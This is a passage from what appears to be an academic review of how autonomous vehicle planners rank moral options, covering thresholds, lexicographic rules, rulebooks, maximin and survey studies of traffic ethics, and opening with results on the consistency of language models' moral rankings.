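Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' rankings are mostly weak or unstable. Yet the answers have a good deal of structure, since 60 per cent of the sets passed the weak test even though only 0.24 per cent of all possible patterns of winners across 21 pairs are transitive. The 13 passes on the mixture test are also not directly comparable with the perfect record of the 28 people. Researchers allow for sampling error when they test people, but when they read probabilities directly from a model, a small excess over the limit can count as a failure.

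Presentation order is a more serious problem, because swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 cases. The researchers had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning to obtain the probabilities, so these results may not hold for systems that reason before answering.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test. Gemini was one of them, although none of its individual sets had passed the mixture test. This is partly because the average of several mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings, so averaging can create this kind of order but never remove it. Pooling survey answers to set a car's moral weights carries the same risk of finding a ranking that no respondent holds.

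### What a cycle would do to a planner

If people's moral preferences are mostly transitive, a car does not need a cyclic rule to represent them. A designer might still want a threshold for its own sake, and would then have to deal with the cycle among x, y and z.

Suppose the planner compares candidates one pair at a time and keeps the winner. If it starts with x and y, y wins and then loses to z. If it starts with y and z, z wins and then loses to x. If it starts with x and z, x wins and then loses to y. The car carries out whichever manoeuvre comes last in the list, so the pedestrian's risk depends on the order in which the software generated the candidates.

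The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump, in which someone pays a little for each swap around the cycle and ends up with what she started with. Cyclic preferences are also dangerous when a car replans, because a car that kept comparing its current plan with one alternative could switch from x to y to z and back to x, with less time and road left after each change.

One simple way to keep the threshold and avoid the cycle is to find the lowest pedestrian risk among all the candidates, keep every candidate within 0.05 of it, and choose the one that is safest for the occupant. This keeps x and y and selects y. But the choice between y and z then depends on whether x is available. Without x, the lowest pedestrian risk is 0.14, z is within 0.05 of it, and the car switches from y to z, even though it would not have chosen x.

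Alternatively, the planner can sort pedestrian risk into fixed bands, such as 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.15 to 0.20, and treat all risks in a band as equal. The ranking is then y, x, z in every menu. The drawback is that the difference between 0.149 and 0.151 becomes decisive, while the planner ignores the larger difference between 0.101 and 0.149. Bands are probably still the better choice for a car, because an engineer can at least predict how the planner will rank the options.

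Both methods assume that the threshold should be kept. Tversky introduced it because of noise, and a planner's risk estimates are noisy, but that is a poor reason to ignore a difference altogether. Suppose the estimated difference of 0.04 between x and y has a standard error of 0.05. With normally distributed errors and no other information, there is a 79 per cent chance that x is safer for the pedestrian. A threshold discards this information, which a planner that weighs expected harm would use. Errors may also affect neighbouring trajectories similarly, since the same network predicts where the pedestrian will go. In that case, the difference between two risks is more reliable than either risk alone.

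The other defence is that some differences are too small to matter morally, however accurately the car can measure them. This is plausible for a single comparison, but small differences accumulate. Two steps that the rule treats as negligible raise the pedestrian's risk from 0.10 to 0.18. Differences also accumulate across a fleet, where an extra risk of 0.05 means five more serious injuries in every hundred such emergencies. To meet this objection, the threshold would have to be far smaller, and the first attribute would then settle nearly every choice.

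## Ranking by strict priority: lexicographic rules and rulebooks

A designer who wants to avoid both weights and thresholds can use a lexicographic ordering, which puts the attributes in a fixed order of importance. The planner ranks the options on the first attribute, uses the second only to break ties on the first, and uses the third only to break any ties that remain, much as a dictionary sorts words letter by letter.

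Suppose the designer puts lawfulness first and the occupant's risk second. Of the three manoeuvres in the earlier example, crossing the solid line (C) is ruled out because it is unlawful. Braking in lane (A) gives the occupant a risk of 0.02 and swerving to the barrier (B) a risk of 0.20, so the car brakes. The utility function with equal weights instead ranked C or B highest, depending on the penalty for breaking the rule.

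The pedestrian's risk, the cyclist's risk, the occupant's risk and lawfulness can be ranked in 24 orders. A wins under ten of them, B under ten and C under four. C wins only if the pedestrian's and the occupant's risks take the top two places. Elimination by aspects gave the same proportions because, with equal weights, it draws one of these orders at random.

Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, call lexicographic orderings noncompensatory because no advantage on a lower attribute can make up for a disadvantage on a higher one. They also note that researchers who run choice experiments in health care sometimes delete answers that look lexicographic. Weights estimated from the remaining answers describe only the people who were willing to trade one attribute for another.

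### Why large weights can only imitate it

Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a lexicographic ordering over two continuous attributes cannot be represented by a utility function. Suppose a rule ranks options by the pedestrian's risk and uses the occupant's risk only to break ties, and each risk can take any value from 0 to 1. At each level of pedestrian risk, a utility function would have to give a higher number to the option in which the occupant is safe than to the one in which she is certain to be injured. These two numbers mark the ends of an interval. The intervals for different levels never overlap, because any option with a lower pedestrian risk beats any option with a higher one. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so each level of risk would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

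The difficulty disappears if risks take only discrete values. If the planner rounds every risk to the nearest 0.01, the smallest possible advantage on the pedestrian's risk is 0.01 and the largest possible disadvantage on the occupant's is 1. Weighting the pedestrian's risk more than 100 times as heavily as the occupant's then reproduces the lexicographic ordering exactly. With a third attribute, the top weight has to be more than 10,000 times the lowest, and with twelve it has to be about 10²² times the lowest. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so rounding would erase the lowest attributes from such a sum.

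A planner that picks from a list of candidates doesn't need a utility function, because it can compare them attribute by attribute. Debreu's result matters more for a planner that searches a continuous range of steering and braking inputs, since standard solvers need a single smooth function to minimise. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lexicographic Descent* that a finite weighted sum generally allows trade-offs between priority levels, and that exact representations, where they exist, are usually discontinuous.

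Strict priority also conflicts with the standard method for obtaining cardinal utilities, in which a middle outcome's utility is set by the probability that makes a gamble between the best and worst outcomes equally good. Suppose that avoiding injury to a pedestrian has strict priority over avoiding damage to the car. The middle outcome is a dented car, and the gamble is between no harm and an injured pedestrian. The gamble is worse than the dent if it carries any chance of injury and better if it carries none. No probability makes the two equally good, so the method cannot assign the dent a utility.

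### Rulebooks

Engineers at the self-driving car company nuTonomy developed rulebooks, a more flexible form of priority ordering, for their vehicles. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rulebook as a finite set of rules with a priority pre-order. Each rule is a violation metric, a function that gives every possible outcome a number from 0 (full compliance) upwards. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene.

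The metrics are graded because a car may have to break a rule and should then break it as little as possible. If a speed rule scores 1 for any excess, slowing down doesn't improve the score while the car is still above the limit. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, possibly multiplied by the greatest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. No outcome counts as infeasible, so the car can still look for the least terrible outcome when all of them are terrible.

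A rulebook can give one rule priority over another, rank the two equally, or leave their priority open. This pre-order on rules induces a pre-order on outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less than y does. Censi and colleagues prove that this relation is transitive. If the rules form a single ranked list, the ordering of outcomes is lexicographic.

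Their example is a car that comes up behind an obstacle and has four possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: pass within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
| c: pass across the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
| d: pass more widely | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Not being blocked has the highest priority, and a short path has the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, and neither has priority over the other. Trajectory a is then the worst, and c beats d because it is shorter. But b and c remain unranked, since b does worse on clearance, c does worse on lane keeping, and no higher rule separates them. If the designer puts clearance above lane keeping, the ranking becomes c, d, b, a, while the opposite priority gives b, c, d, a.

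Censi and colleagues regard the gaps as useful. A regulator could fix the few priorities that matter to the public and leave the rest to manufacturers, who may complete the rulebook in three ways. They can add a priority between two rules that had none; merge rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding them up with positive weights; or add a new rule below all the existing ones. A theorem guarantees that none of these steps reverses a strict ranking in the original rulebook. The new rule has to go at the bottom because a rule added higher up could reverse such a ranking.

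The gaps can be large, however. A rulebook that only puts everyone's safety above lawfulness would leave A, B and C unranked, because each option is safer for at least one person than either of the others. If the designer gives the three people's risks equal rank and adds them up, C comes first. If she also moves lawfulness above this combined rule, B comes first. Adding the risks reintroduces weights, but only among rules of the same rank.

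In one test on nuTonomy's research car, Censi and colleagues simulated two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and approached slowly. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When a single rule scored all collisions by expected impact speed, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault had priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed. This priority is morally questionable if people in both vehicles could be hurt, though it may make legal sense.

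The test provides little evidence of how well the method copes with real traffic. Censi and colleagues report that their production code used about 15 rules. They estimate that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They rank human safety first and regard the other priorities between groups as open to debate. They think national or global regulation should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public discussion.

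### From a ranked list to a controller

A rulebook only ranks trajectories, so Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, built a controller that produces them. They require that, of any two rules, either one outranks the other or both have equal priority, so the rules fall into completely ordered priority classes.

The controller first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest-priority class of rules, then the second-lowest alone, then those two together, then the third-lowest alone, and so on until some trajectory becomes possible. With a dozen classes, it may have to try up to 4,096 combinations. For each one, it solves a small optimisation problem at every time step, usually in less than a hundredth of a second. It minimises a weighted sum of squared violations, along with abrupt changes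 in acceleration and steering, so the weights rather than the priority order determine how far each relaxed rule is violated.

Xiao and colleagues rank finished trajectories more coarsely than a true lexicographic rule would. They compare the highest class that each trajectory violates and prefer the trajectory for which that class is lower. If the highest class is the same for both, they prefer the trajectory with the smaller maximum score in that class. If those scores are also equal, the trajectories count as equally good, even if one breaks several lower rules and the other doesn't.

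In their simulations, the controller had eight rules about clearance, lanes, speed and comfort. In one scenario, the car approached a parked vehicle as somebody was getting out of it. The controller relaxed only the lowest-priority rule, the minimum speed, and stopped behind the parked vehicle. This was the best trajectory under the priorities, but the researchers remark that it might not be desirable. They then relaxed lane keeping and comfort as well, and the car drove round the parked vehicle. The new trajectory broke the lane rule slightly (0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1), so by their own ranking it was worse than stopping. A human driver would probably have gone round too, which suggests that the ranking was wrong.

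The more common way to optimise a ranked list of rules is to solve one problem for each. The software minimises violation of the first rule, then minimises violation of the second without making the first any worse, and continues down the list. A controller that repeats this over a short horizon as the vehicle drives is using a form of lexicographic model predictive control. Penlington and colleagues cite an ethical decision-making platform by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) that uses lexicographic optimisation in this kind of controller.

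Solving one rule at a time has a practical weakness. While the software works on the first rule, it ignores all the others, and it may settle on a solution from which they cannot move it. Penlington and colleagues instead minimise one weighted sum whose weights change during the search:

F(x, k) = g₀(k) · r₀(x) + g₁(k) · r₁(x) + … , where gᵢ₊₁(k) / gᵢ(k) approaches 0 as k grows

Here r₀ is the most important rule and k counts the rounds of the search. Suppose x violates the first rule by 0.001 less than y but the second by 0.5 more. The sum ranks x ahead once the second weight falls below 1/500 of the first. For any two trajectories, the sum agrees with the lexicographic ordering from some round onward. The method is still consistent with Debreu's result, because that round depends on the pair and in general no finite k is large enough for all pairs.

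The search's success depends heavily on how fast the weights shrink. In a test problem with two rules, the researchers started the search from 10,000 random points. When the second rule's weight shrank exponentially, only 2.5 per cent of the searches reached the true optimum. A slower schedule raised this to 73.5 per cent, and the slowest to 100 per cent. In general, the method guarantees only that the search approaches points where no small change improves the first rule.

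Penlington and colleagues also compared both methods in simulations of traffic recorded by Waymo. Each planner received the same five ranked rules and chose acceleration and curvature for the next four seconds, ten times a second. They tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios. In two of the others, the planner that took one rule at a time left the road and stopped. The researchers then built 15 variants of a scenario in which a vehicle cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. The planner that took one rule at a time stayed behind the vehicle every time, while Lexicographic Descent changed lane in 14 variants and did better by the ranking in 13. The table shows average violations over the 15 variants, with the most important rule on the left.

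| Method | Collision | Carriageway | Speed limit | Arrival | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic Descent | 0.0038 | 0.051 | 0.00035 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| One rule at a time | 0.00006 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.026 |

If we apply the ranking to these averages, the older method wins because it has the lower collision score. A few bad runs can outweigh a large improvement in arrival times in all the other runs. The count of 13 also depends on the researchers' decision to treat differences of up to 0.001 on a rule as ties.

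### Ranking harms and ranking people

The rules in these controllers mostly concern traffic. Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, rank moral concerns instead. When no safe manoeuvre is left, the car evaluates the remaining ones against eight concerns, in an order that depends on the ethical theory the user chooses. The table gives the first three concerns in each order. "Outsiders" are pedestrians and bystanders.

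| Setting | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | harm the fewest people | least damage to any person | passengers and outsiders equally |
| Distributive justice | least damage to any person | harm the fewest people | passengers and outsiders equally |
| Deontology | outsiders, and children or incapacitated passengers | harm the fewest people | least damage to any person |
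| Kantian | outsiders | harm the fewest people | passengers |
| Altruism | outsiders | passengers | harm the fewest people |
| Ethical egoism | passengers | outsiders | harm the fewest people |

Animals and objects always come last. Legal requirements limit the choice, and egoism applies only if there are as many passengers as people outside.

If we measure harm by the probability of serious injury, the utilitarian and distributive settings select C in the running example, while the deontological, Kantian and altruist settings select B. If the law excludes C, all five of these settings select B and only egoism selects A. The legal limits then remove most of the choice the system was meant to offer.

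The rankings are also doubtful versions of the theories. A car that puts the number of people harmed strictly above the damage to each would kill one person rather than bruise two. No utilitarian would accept this, because utilitarianism adds up harms and is therefore compensatory. The selection rule is also unclear. The paper describes a car that picks the manoeuvre satisfying the most constraints, but then several minor constraints could override the most important one.

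The 2020 paper contains no tests. In her doctoral thesis, *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*, Millan Blanquel (2021) gives each of five settings its own algorithm and simulates them. In the first scenario, the car turned left under every setting. In the second, the utilitarian car kept going and harmed one person, while the Kantian and altruist cars turned left to avoid the pedestrians, although this was more dangerous for the altruist's passengers. She concludes that the system follows the theories, but the simulations can only show that it follows the rankings it was given.

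Ethical Valence Theory ranks people rather than kinds of harm. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) assume that every road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed, and that the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each road user also has a valence, a rank based on how acceptable the public would find it to protect them. In their example, young pedestrians rank highest, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers.

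A moral profile then combines ranks and harms. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car minimises expected harm to the highest-ranked person, unless this would put its own passengers at severe risk, in which case it protects them. Under "threshold egoism", the car protects its passengers unless this would put someone of higher rank at severe risk. A collision counts as severe if it changes a person's speed by more than a set amount, such as 7.78 metres per second in a frontal crash or 6.94 for a pedestrian. At most of these thresholds, the chance of serious injury is about 10 per cent.

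Evans and colleagues work through a case in which the car must hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall.

| Profile | At 15 metres per second | At 7.5 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | hits the pedestrian | hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | hits the wall | hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, hitting the wall would put the passengers at severe risk, so the altruist car protects them and runs over the pedestrian. For the egoist car, the pedestrian's risk is severe at this speed, so it hits the wall. At the lower speed, neither collision exceeds its threshold, and the altruist car hits the wall while the egoist car runs over the pedestrian.

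Unlike a fixed ranking of people, the theory takes severity into account. But somewhere between the two speeds, a tiny increase in speed makes the altruist car switch abruptly from hitting the wall to hitting the pedestrian, and by then the impact is severe for the pedestrian too. The harm estimates also ignore much that affects an injury, such as posture and the structure of the vehicle, so the car cannot determine precisely which side of the threshold it is on.

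Ranking people by age also conflicts with the German rule against distinctions based on personal features. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest ranking types of road user by vulnerability instead. They present the theory as a framework that allows many rankings. The worked cases are simulated calculations, so they are not evidence that the public would accept the results.

### Putting the worst-off first

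Derek Leben's 2017 algorithm avoids ranking people by who they are. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy. Leben argues that people who didn't know whether they would be the pedestrian, the cyclist or the occupant in a crash would want to make the worst position as good as possible.

As Millan Blanquel and colleagues summarise it, the algorithm takes each person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre. It finds the lowest probability for each manoeuvre and keeps the manoeuvres where that probability is highest, a strategy called maximin. If several remain, it repeats the comparison until one is left, and chooses at random between manoeuvres that tie throughout. Without the repetition, maximin could accept a manoeuvre that is worse for one person and better for nobody.

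In the running example, we can use the probability of avoiding serious injury in place of survival.

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Occupant | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| B: swerve to the barrier | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C: cross the solid line | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The algorithm selects C without anyone having to set a weight. Unlike the Munich planner's worst-off term, it accounts for how likely each harm is.

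Geoff Keeling objected in 2018 that the algorithm gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off person. In an invented example, one manoeuvre gives a single person a 50 per cent chance of survival and leaves twenty others safe, while another gives all 21 a 51 per cent chance. Maximin selects the second because it raises the lowest chance of survival by one percentage point, even though it also raises the expected number of deaths from 0.5 to about 10.3.

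The case also undermines the argument from self-interest. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 21 people would survive the first manoeuvre with a probability of almost 98 per cent and the second with 51 per cent. It is hard to see why she would choose the second. The economist John Harsanyi made a similar objection to Rawls, arguing that a rational person who might be anyone would maximise average utility. Rawls's reasons for extreme caution applied to people choosing basic institutions who could not estimate the probabilities, whereas Leben's algorithm requires those probabilities as input.

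A defender could reply that each person's claim should be judged separately, and that nobody in the second group has as strong a complaint as the single person in the first. This is a serious position in ethics, and Evans and colleagues also refuse to add up claims. But the strongest complaints here differ by one percentage point, and only an extreme version of the view would let such a difference outweigh twenty people's safety.

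### A tiny gain against a large loss

Every strict ordering is open to a version of this objection. Suppose the car has a fourth manoeuvre, D, which is lawful, gives the pedestrian a risk of 0.01 and the occupant a risk of 0.021, and doesn't endanger the cyclist. The rule that puts lawfulness first and the occupant's risk second still selects braking in lane, because 0.020 is less than 0.021. Compared with D, that choice lowers the occupant's risk by 0.001 but raises the pedestrian's by 0.29.

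Goswami and colleagues reply that a lexicographic rule is unreasonable mainly because of such marginal differences, and that many choices don't involve any. Two smartphones that differ in price or storage usually differ by a noticeable amount. The same is true of some attributes in traffic, such as whether a street is one-way, but not of risk. A planner generates hundreds of similar trajectories whose estimated risks differ in the third or fourth decimal place. Exact ties are then so rare that the attributes ranked below the first risk almost never affect the choice.

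Rulebooks handle this better, because most violation metrics cannot go below zero. If a rule requires a metre of clearance, all trajectories that leave at least a metre score zero and tie, so lower rules determine the choice between them. In ordinary driving, many candidates satisfy all the safety rules, so strict priority causes little trouble. In a dilemma, where the moral stakes are highest, no candidate scores zero, so these ties disappear.

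The answer also depends on what the rule measures. If the top rule measured the probability of injuring someone, almost no trajectory would score zero, and staying parked would rank above driving because progress is a lower priority.

Under strict priority, a tiny violation of a higher rule can outweigh much larger violations of lower ones, even in ordinary traffic. Xiao and colleagues used their ranking to pass or fail hand-drawn trajectories. One trajectory violated the rule on clearance from moving vehicles by 0.01 and the lane rule by 0.025. It failed because the controller found an alternative that kept the required clearance, even though it violated the lane rule by 0.028 and the minimum speed rule by 0.742. The researchers warn that their procedure may fail too many trajectories over slight differences, and suggest a "provisional pass" that would trigger further investigation.

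Thresholds are the obvious remedy, and fixed bands avoid the cycles that Tversky's semiorder can cause. If all occupant risks up to 0.05 count as zero, A and D tie on occupant risk, so the car compares the risks to the pedestrian and chooses D. But if D's risk to the occupant were 0.051 instead of 0.021, the car would brake in lane again and accept the same danger to the pedestrian. The threshold makes such sacrifices rarer but does not limit how much additional risk the car can impose on the pedestrian.

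Grouping limits the objection to conflicts between levels. If the occupant's and the pedestrian's risks share a level and the planner adds them, D scores 0.031 and A scores 0.32, and no small change in either risk can reverse the result. Lawfulness would still rule D out if it took one wheel slightly over the solid line. Moving lawfulness into the same level would solve this too, but each merger requires another weight, and once only one level is left, the rulebook is an ethical utility function.

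A designer therefore has to decide which attributes should never be traded against each other. Injury and passenger comfort are a plausible pair, provided that the injury rule has a minimum threshold. Strict priority then differs little from a very large weight, and the designer does not have to defend a particular number. Putting the risks to two different people on separate levels is a poor choice, because small differences between those risks are common and losses on the lower level can be fatal.

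## Degrees and context in everyday traffic judgements

The choice between weights, thresholds and priorities for a car's ranking depends on the judgements the ranking has to reproduce. Most of the data on moral preferences in traffic come from dilemmas where someone is certain to die. Everyday driving mainly involves smaller decisions, such as whether to stop at a yellow light or how much room to leave a cyclist, and researchers have only recently begun to study how people judge them.

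### The driver, the deed and the outcome

According to the agent-deed-consequence (ADC) model, people judge conduct by the person's character and intentions, whether the act follows the rules, and its consequences. An ambulance driver who drives carefully and delivers a patient who recovers does well on all three. Cases are harder to judge when the three conflict, as when a drug dealer drives carefully to get a bleeding child to hospital but the child dies. Veljko Dubljević proposed the model for autonomous vehicles in 2020, and Dario Cecchini and colleagues developed it further for traffic in 2023.

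*Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test in traffic scenarios. The participants, who all had at least a master's degree in philosophy, read two stories. In one, a caring or abusive father is late taking his child to school and reaches a yellow light. He either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the other, a son drives his disabled mother's cat to the vet. Each story had eight versions, one for every combination of good and bad agent, deed and consequence. Participants read one version of each story and rated the man's conduct from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). The analysis excluded 32 people who had given the same answer throughout, leaving 274.

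Across both stories, following the rules raised the rating by 2.73 points, a good agent raised it by about 2.1, and a good outcome by 1.08. The average ratings for the school run also show an interaction.

| Parent | Sped up | Stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 2.87 | 4.67 | 1.80 |
| Caring | 4.59 | 7.77 | 3.18 |

A caring parent got more credit than an abusive one for stopping at the light. A good outcome also helped the caring parent more, adding 2.1 points compared with 0.8 for the abusive parent.

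This is weaker evidence against adding than it looks. Any two positive weights would give the highest rating to the caring parent who stops and the lowest to the abusive parent who speeds up. Stopping raised the rating by 63 per cent for the abusive parent and 69 per cent for the caring one, so the interaction almost disappears on a logarithmic scale. The interaction between agent and outcome also shrinks, but less (22 against 41 per cent). Whether adding is adequate therefore depends partly on whether a step from 3 to 5 means as much as a step from 5 to 7, which a rating scale cannot establish.

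A statistical model with the three components and the participants' ethical outlook accounted for about 49 per cent of the variation in ratings of the school run story, but only 8 per cent for the cat story. Pflanzer and colleagues suspect that the cat story failed to convey the three components properly, and they dropped it from their later tests. Participants may also have thought the son's character, shown through his attitude to a stray dog, was irrelevant to how he drove.

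A questionnaire sorted the participants into 159 virtue ethicists, 78 utilitarians and 37 deontologists, who judge acts mainly by duties and rules. The three groups did not differ significantly in how they weighed the components, but fewer than five deontologists on average read each version of a story, and a sample that small could easily miss a real difference. Dubljević's claim in a press release, AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions*, that the groups "all reached the same conclusions" is therefore too strong.

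The model is also awkward to apply to a car, which has no character. The purpose of the trip might stand in for character, since people may judge a car speeding to a hospital differently from one fleeing the police. Pflanzer and colleagues suggest giving each component a weight and a value between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that their participants knew how each story ended, whereas a planner knows only the risks. Knowing the outcome may make an unlucky driver seem more reckless than a lucky one who took the same risk.

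### Choosing a position between two vehicles

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked participants in a German survey to judge risks instead of outcomes. Participants saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it sideways through 99 positions. Moving the car closer to one road user made a collision with that road user more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position minimised the total probability of a crash. Each participant saw one of 29 situations, which differed in the number of people in the vehicles.

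On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. When the self-driving car was empty, they moved it about 2.3 positions further for each increase of one in the ratio of passengers, or about nine positions further at five to one than at one to one. The effect was similar, at 2.0 positions, when participants imagined themselves inside the car, although leaving the middle raised their own risk of dying.

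Minimising expected deaths would produce this pattern. If the risk of hitting a vehicle falls by a fixed percentage with each step away from it, the position with the fewest expected deaths moves gradually away from the fuller vehicle as the ratio grows. A rule that gave strict priority to avoiding collisions would keep the car in the middle, and strict priority for the larger group would move it as close as possible to the smaller one. However, averages can't show that individuals made graded judgements. If a fifth of the participants had moved the car by 45 positions and the rest had left it in the middle, the average would also be nine.

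A lone cyclist also got slightly more room than a lone car passenger, although a crash would have killed either. The difference was clearly significant only when the vehicle on the other side carried four or five people. Which side the fuller vehicle was on mattered too, though few designers would have thought to include this in a list of moral attributes. Participants gave that vehicle about 3.6 positions less room when it was on the right. Krügel and Uhl suspect that this comes from the German rule that drivers in slow traffic must form an emergency lane to the right of the far left lane.

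The survey began with a representative sample, but only 1,807 of 4,104 people answered both comprehension questions correctly and took part. The final sample may therefore be less representative.

### When the stakes change

Before estimating an ethical goal function, the Dutch group of Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues studied which attributes people consider relevant. For *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (2025), they recruited 100 people under 35 on a campus and showed them pairs of scenarios, one critical (life or death) and one non-critical. Participants rated the relevance of each attribute from 1 to 5, and the ratings of four attributes changed the most between critical and non-critical scenarios.

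| Attribute | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |

Gros and colleagues take this to suggest that the weights in a goal function may have to change with the situation. But a relevance rating reflects how much is at stake as well as the weight given to each unit. Suppose injury is scored 1 for death and 0.05 for a bruise, then multiplied by a weight of 10, while a dented car contributes 1. Injury then contributes 10 in a fatal crash but only 0.5 in one that causes a bruise, so the dent matters more in the minor crash although no weight has changed. The group's later choice experiment is somewhat better evidence that weights change, since responsibility gained weight relative to a traffic violation when lives were at stake.

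About half of the participants thought the list of attributes was incomplete. The omission they mentioned most often was the surroundings, for example whether the car was in the middle of a city or on an empty country road.

### A cyclist and a double yellow line

Context matters most obviously when a car has a good reason to break a traffic rule. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. The researchers asked what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre and sorted the experts' reasons into 13 categories, including safety, compliance with the law, efficiency, comfort, fairness and local customs.

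The experts then watched a video of a car coming up behind a cyclist at twice the cyclist's speed. A solid double yellow line prohibits crossing, and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty. The passenger has an important meeting.

Several experts said the car should cross the line and overtake. Only one, a specialist in law, explicitly said it should stay behind. Those in favour of overtaking argued that a car that follows too closely makes the cyclist uneasy, and that a slow car holds up traffic and frustrates its own passenger. Safety was a reason for both options, because staying behind avoids a risky manoeuvre and overtaking avoids disrupting the traffic. Some experts also assumed different laws. One pointed out that British drivers may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour.

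Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. If strictly obeying the law conflicts with comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should act pragmatically, provided that safety is fully maintained. Obeying the law remains the default, with carefully limited exceptions.

The interviewers asked what the car would do, so only experts who volunteered an opinion said what it should do. The first guideline also needs interpretation. It makes more sense if it means keeping every risk below an acceptable level. It can hardly mean strict priority for the lowest risk, because, as one expert noted, a car that had to avoid all risk might never move.

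### Five requirements

These studies and the earlier experiments on choice suggest five things that a moral ordering for traffic should be able to express.

The first is degree, or how much worse one option is than another. A planner needs this to compare a certain minor harm with a small chance of a serious one. The share of people who accept an action doesn't measure degree. For example, 90 per cent of people might accept stopping at a yellow light and 60 per cent might accept speeding up, but many may see nothing wrong with speeding up while others condemn it.

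The ordering should also allow for differences that are too small to count. None of the traffic studies measured the threshold at which a difference starts to count. Krügel and Uhl found no significant shift from the middle for one passenger against two or against three when the self-driving car was empty and the fuller vehicle was on the right. But they found none for one against five either, so noise is a better explanation than a threshold.

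Features interact when one changes the weight of another or reverses its effect. For instance, one of the experts thought it acceptable to cross the double line if the opposite lane was empty.

Menu dependence has the weakest support in these studies, because the philosophers judged one action at a time and the German participants all chose from the same 99 positions. Most of the evidence for it comes from trolley problems with three options. Still, ordinary moral reasoning includes a modest form of it. For example, crossing a double line is harder to justify if the car could pass legally 50 metres ahead, where the road widens.

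Finally, the ordering should show which actions are permissible. Following the cyclist and overtaking might both be permissible, while in an emergency perhaps no action is. A ranking alone cannot show this, because it is the same whether the best option is excellent or terrible.

### Interaction terms and context-specific weights

An ethical utility function can represent an interaction by including the product of two attributes. For example, the average ratings of the school run fit the formula

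rating = 2.87 + 1.72 C + 1.80 S + 1.38 C·S

where C is 1 if the parent is caring, S is 1 if he stops, and both are otherwise 0. The fit is exact because four numbers can reproduce any four averages, so it does not confirm the formula. The number of terms also grows quickly. With 13 features, one for each of the experts' categories, there are 78 possible pairs and 286 possible triples.

Alternatively, the designer can use different weights in each context. This is simple when the context is clear, but it can produce seriously wrong results when the context depends on the manoeuvres themselves. Suppose the penalty for breaking a traffic rule is 0.10 in ordinary situations and 0.02 in critical ones, and risks above 0.05 count as critical.

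| Manoeuvre | Risk of serious injury | Traffic law | Cost, critical | Cost, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.12 | lawful | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| q | 0.06 | unlawful | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| r | 0.03 | unlawful | 0.05 | 0.13 |

If the planner classifies each manoeuvre by its own risk, q is critical and gets a penalty of 0.08, while r is ordinary and gets a penalty of 0.13. The planner then ranks q above r, although both break the same rule and q is twice as dangerous.

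The designer could instead classify the whole situation, and call it critical only if every available manoeuvre has a risk above 0.05. When only p and q are available, the situation is critical and the car chooses q. If a safer manoeuvre, r, is also available, the situation is ordinary and the full penalty applies. The car then chooses p, which has the lowest cost but twice the risk of q.

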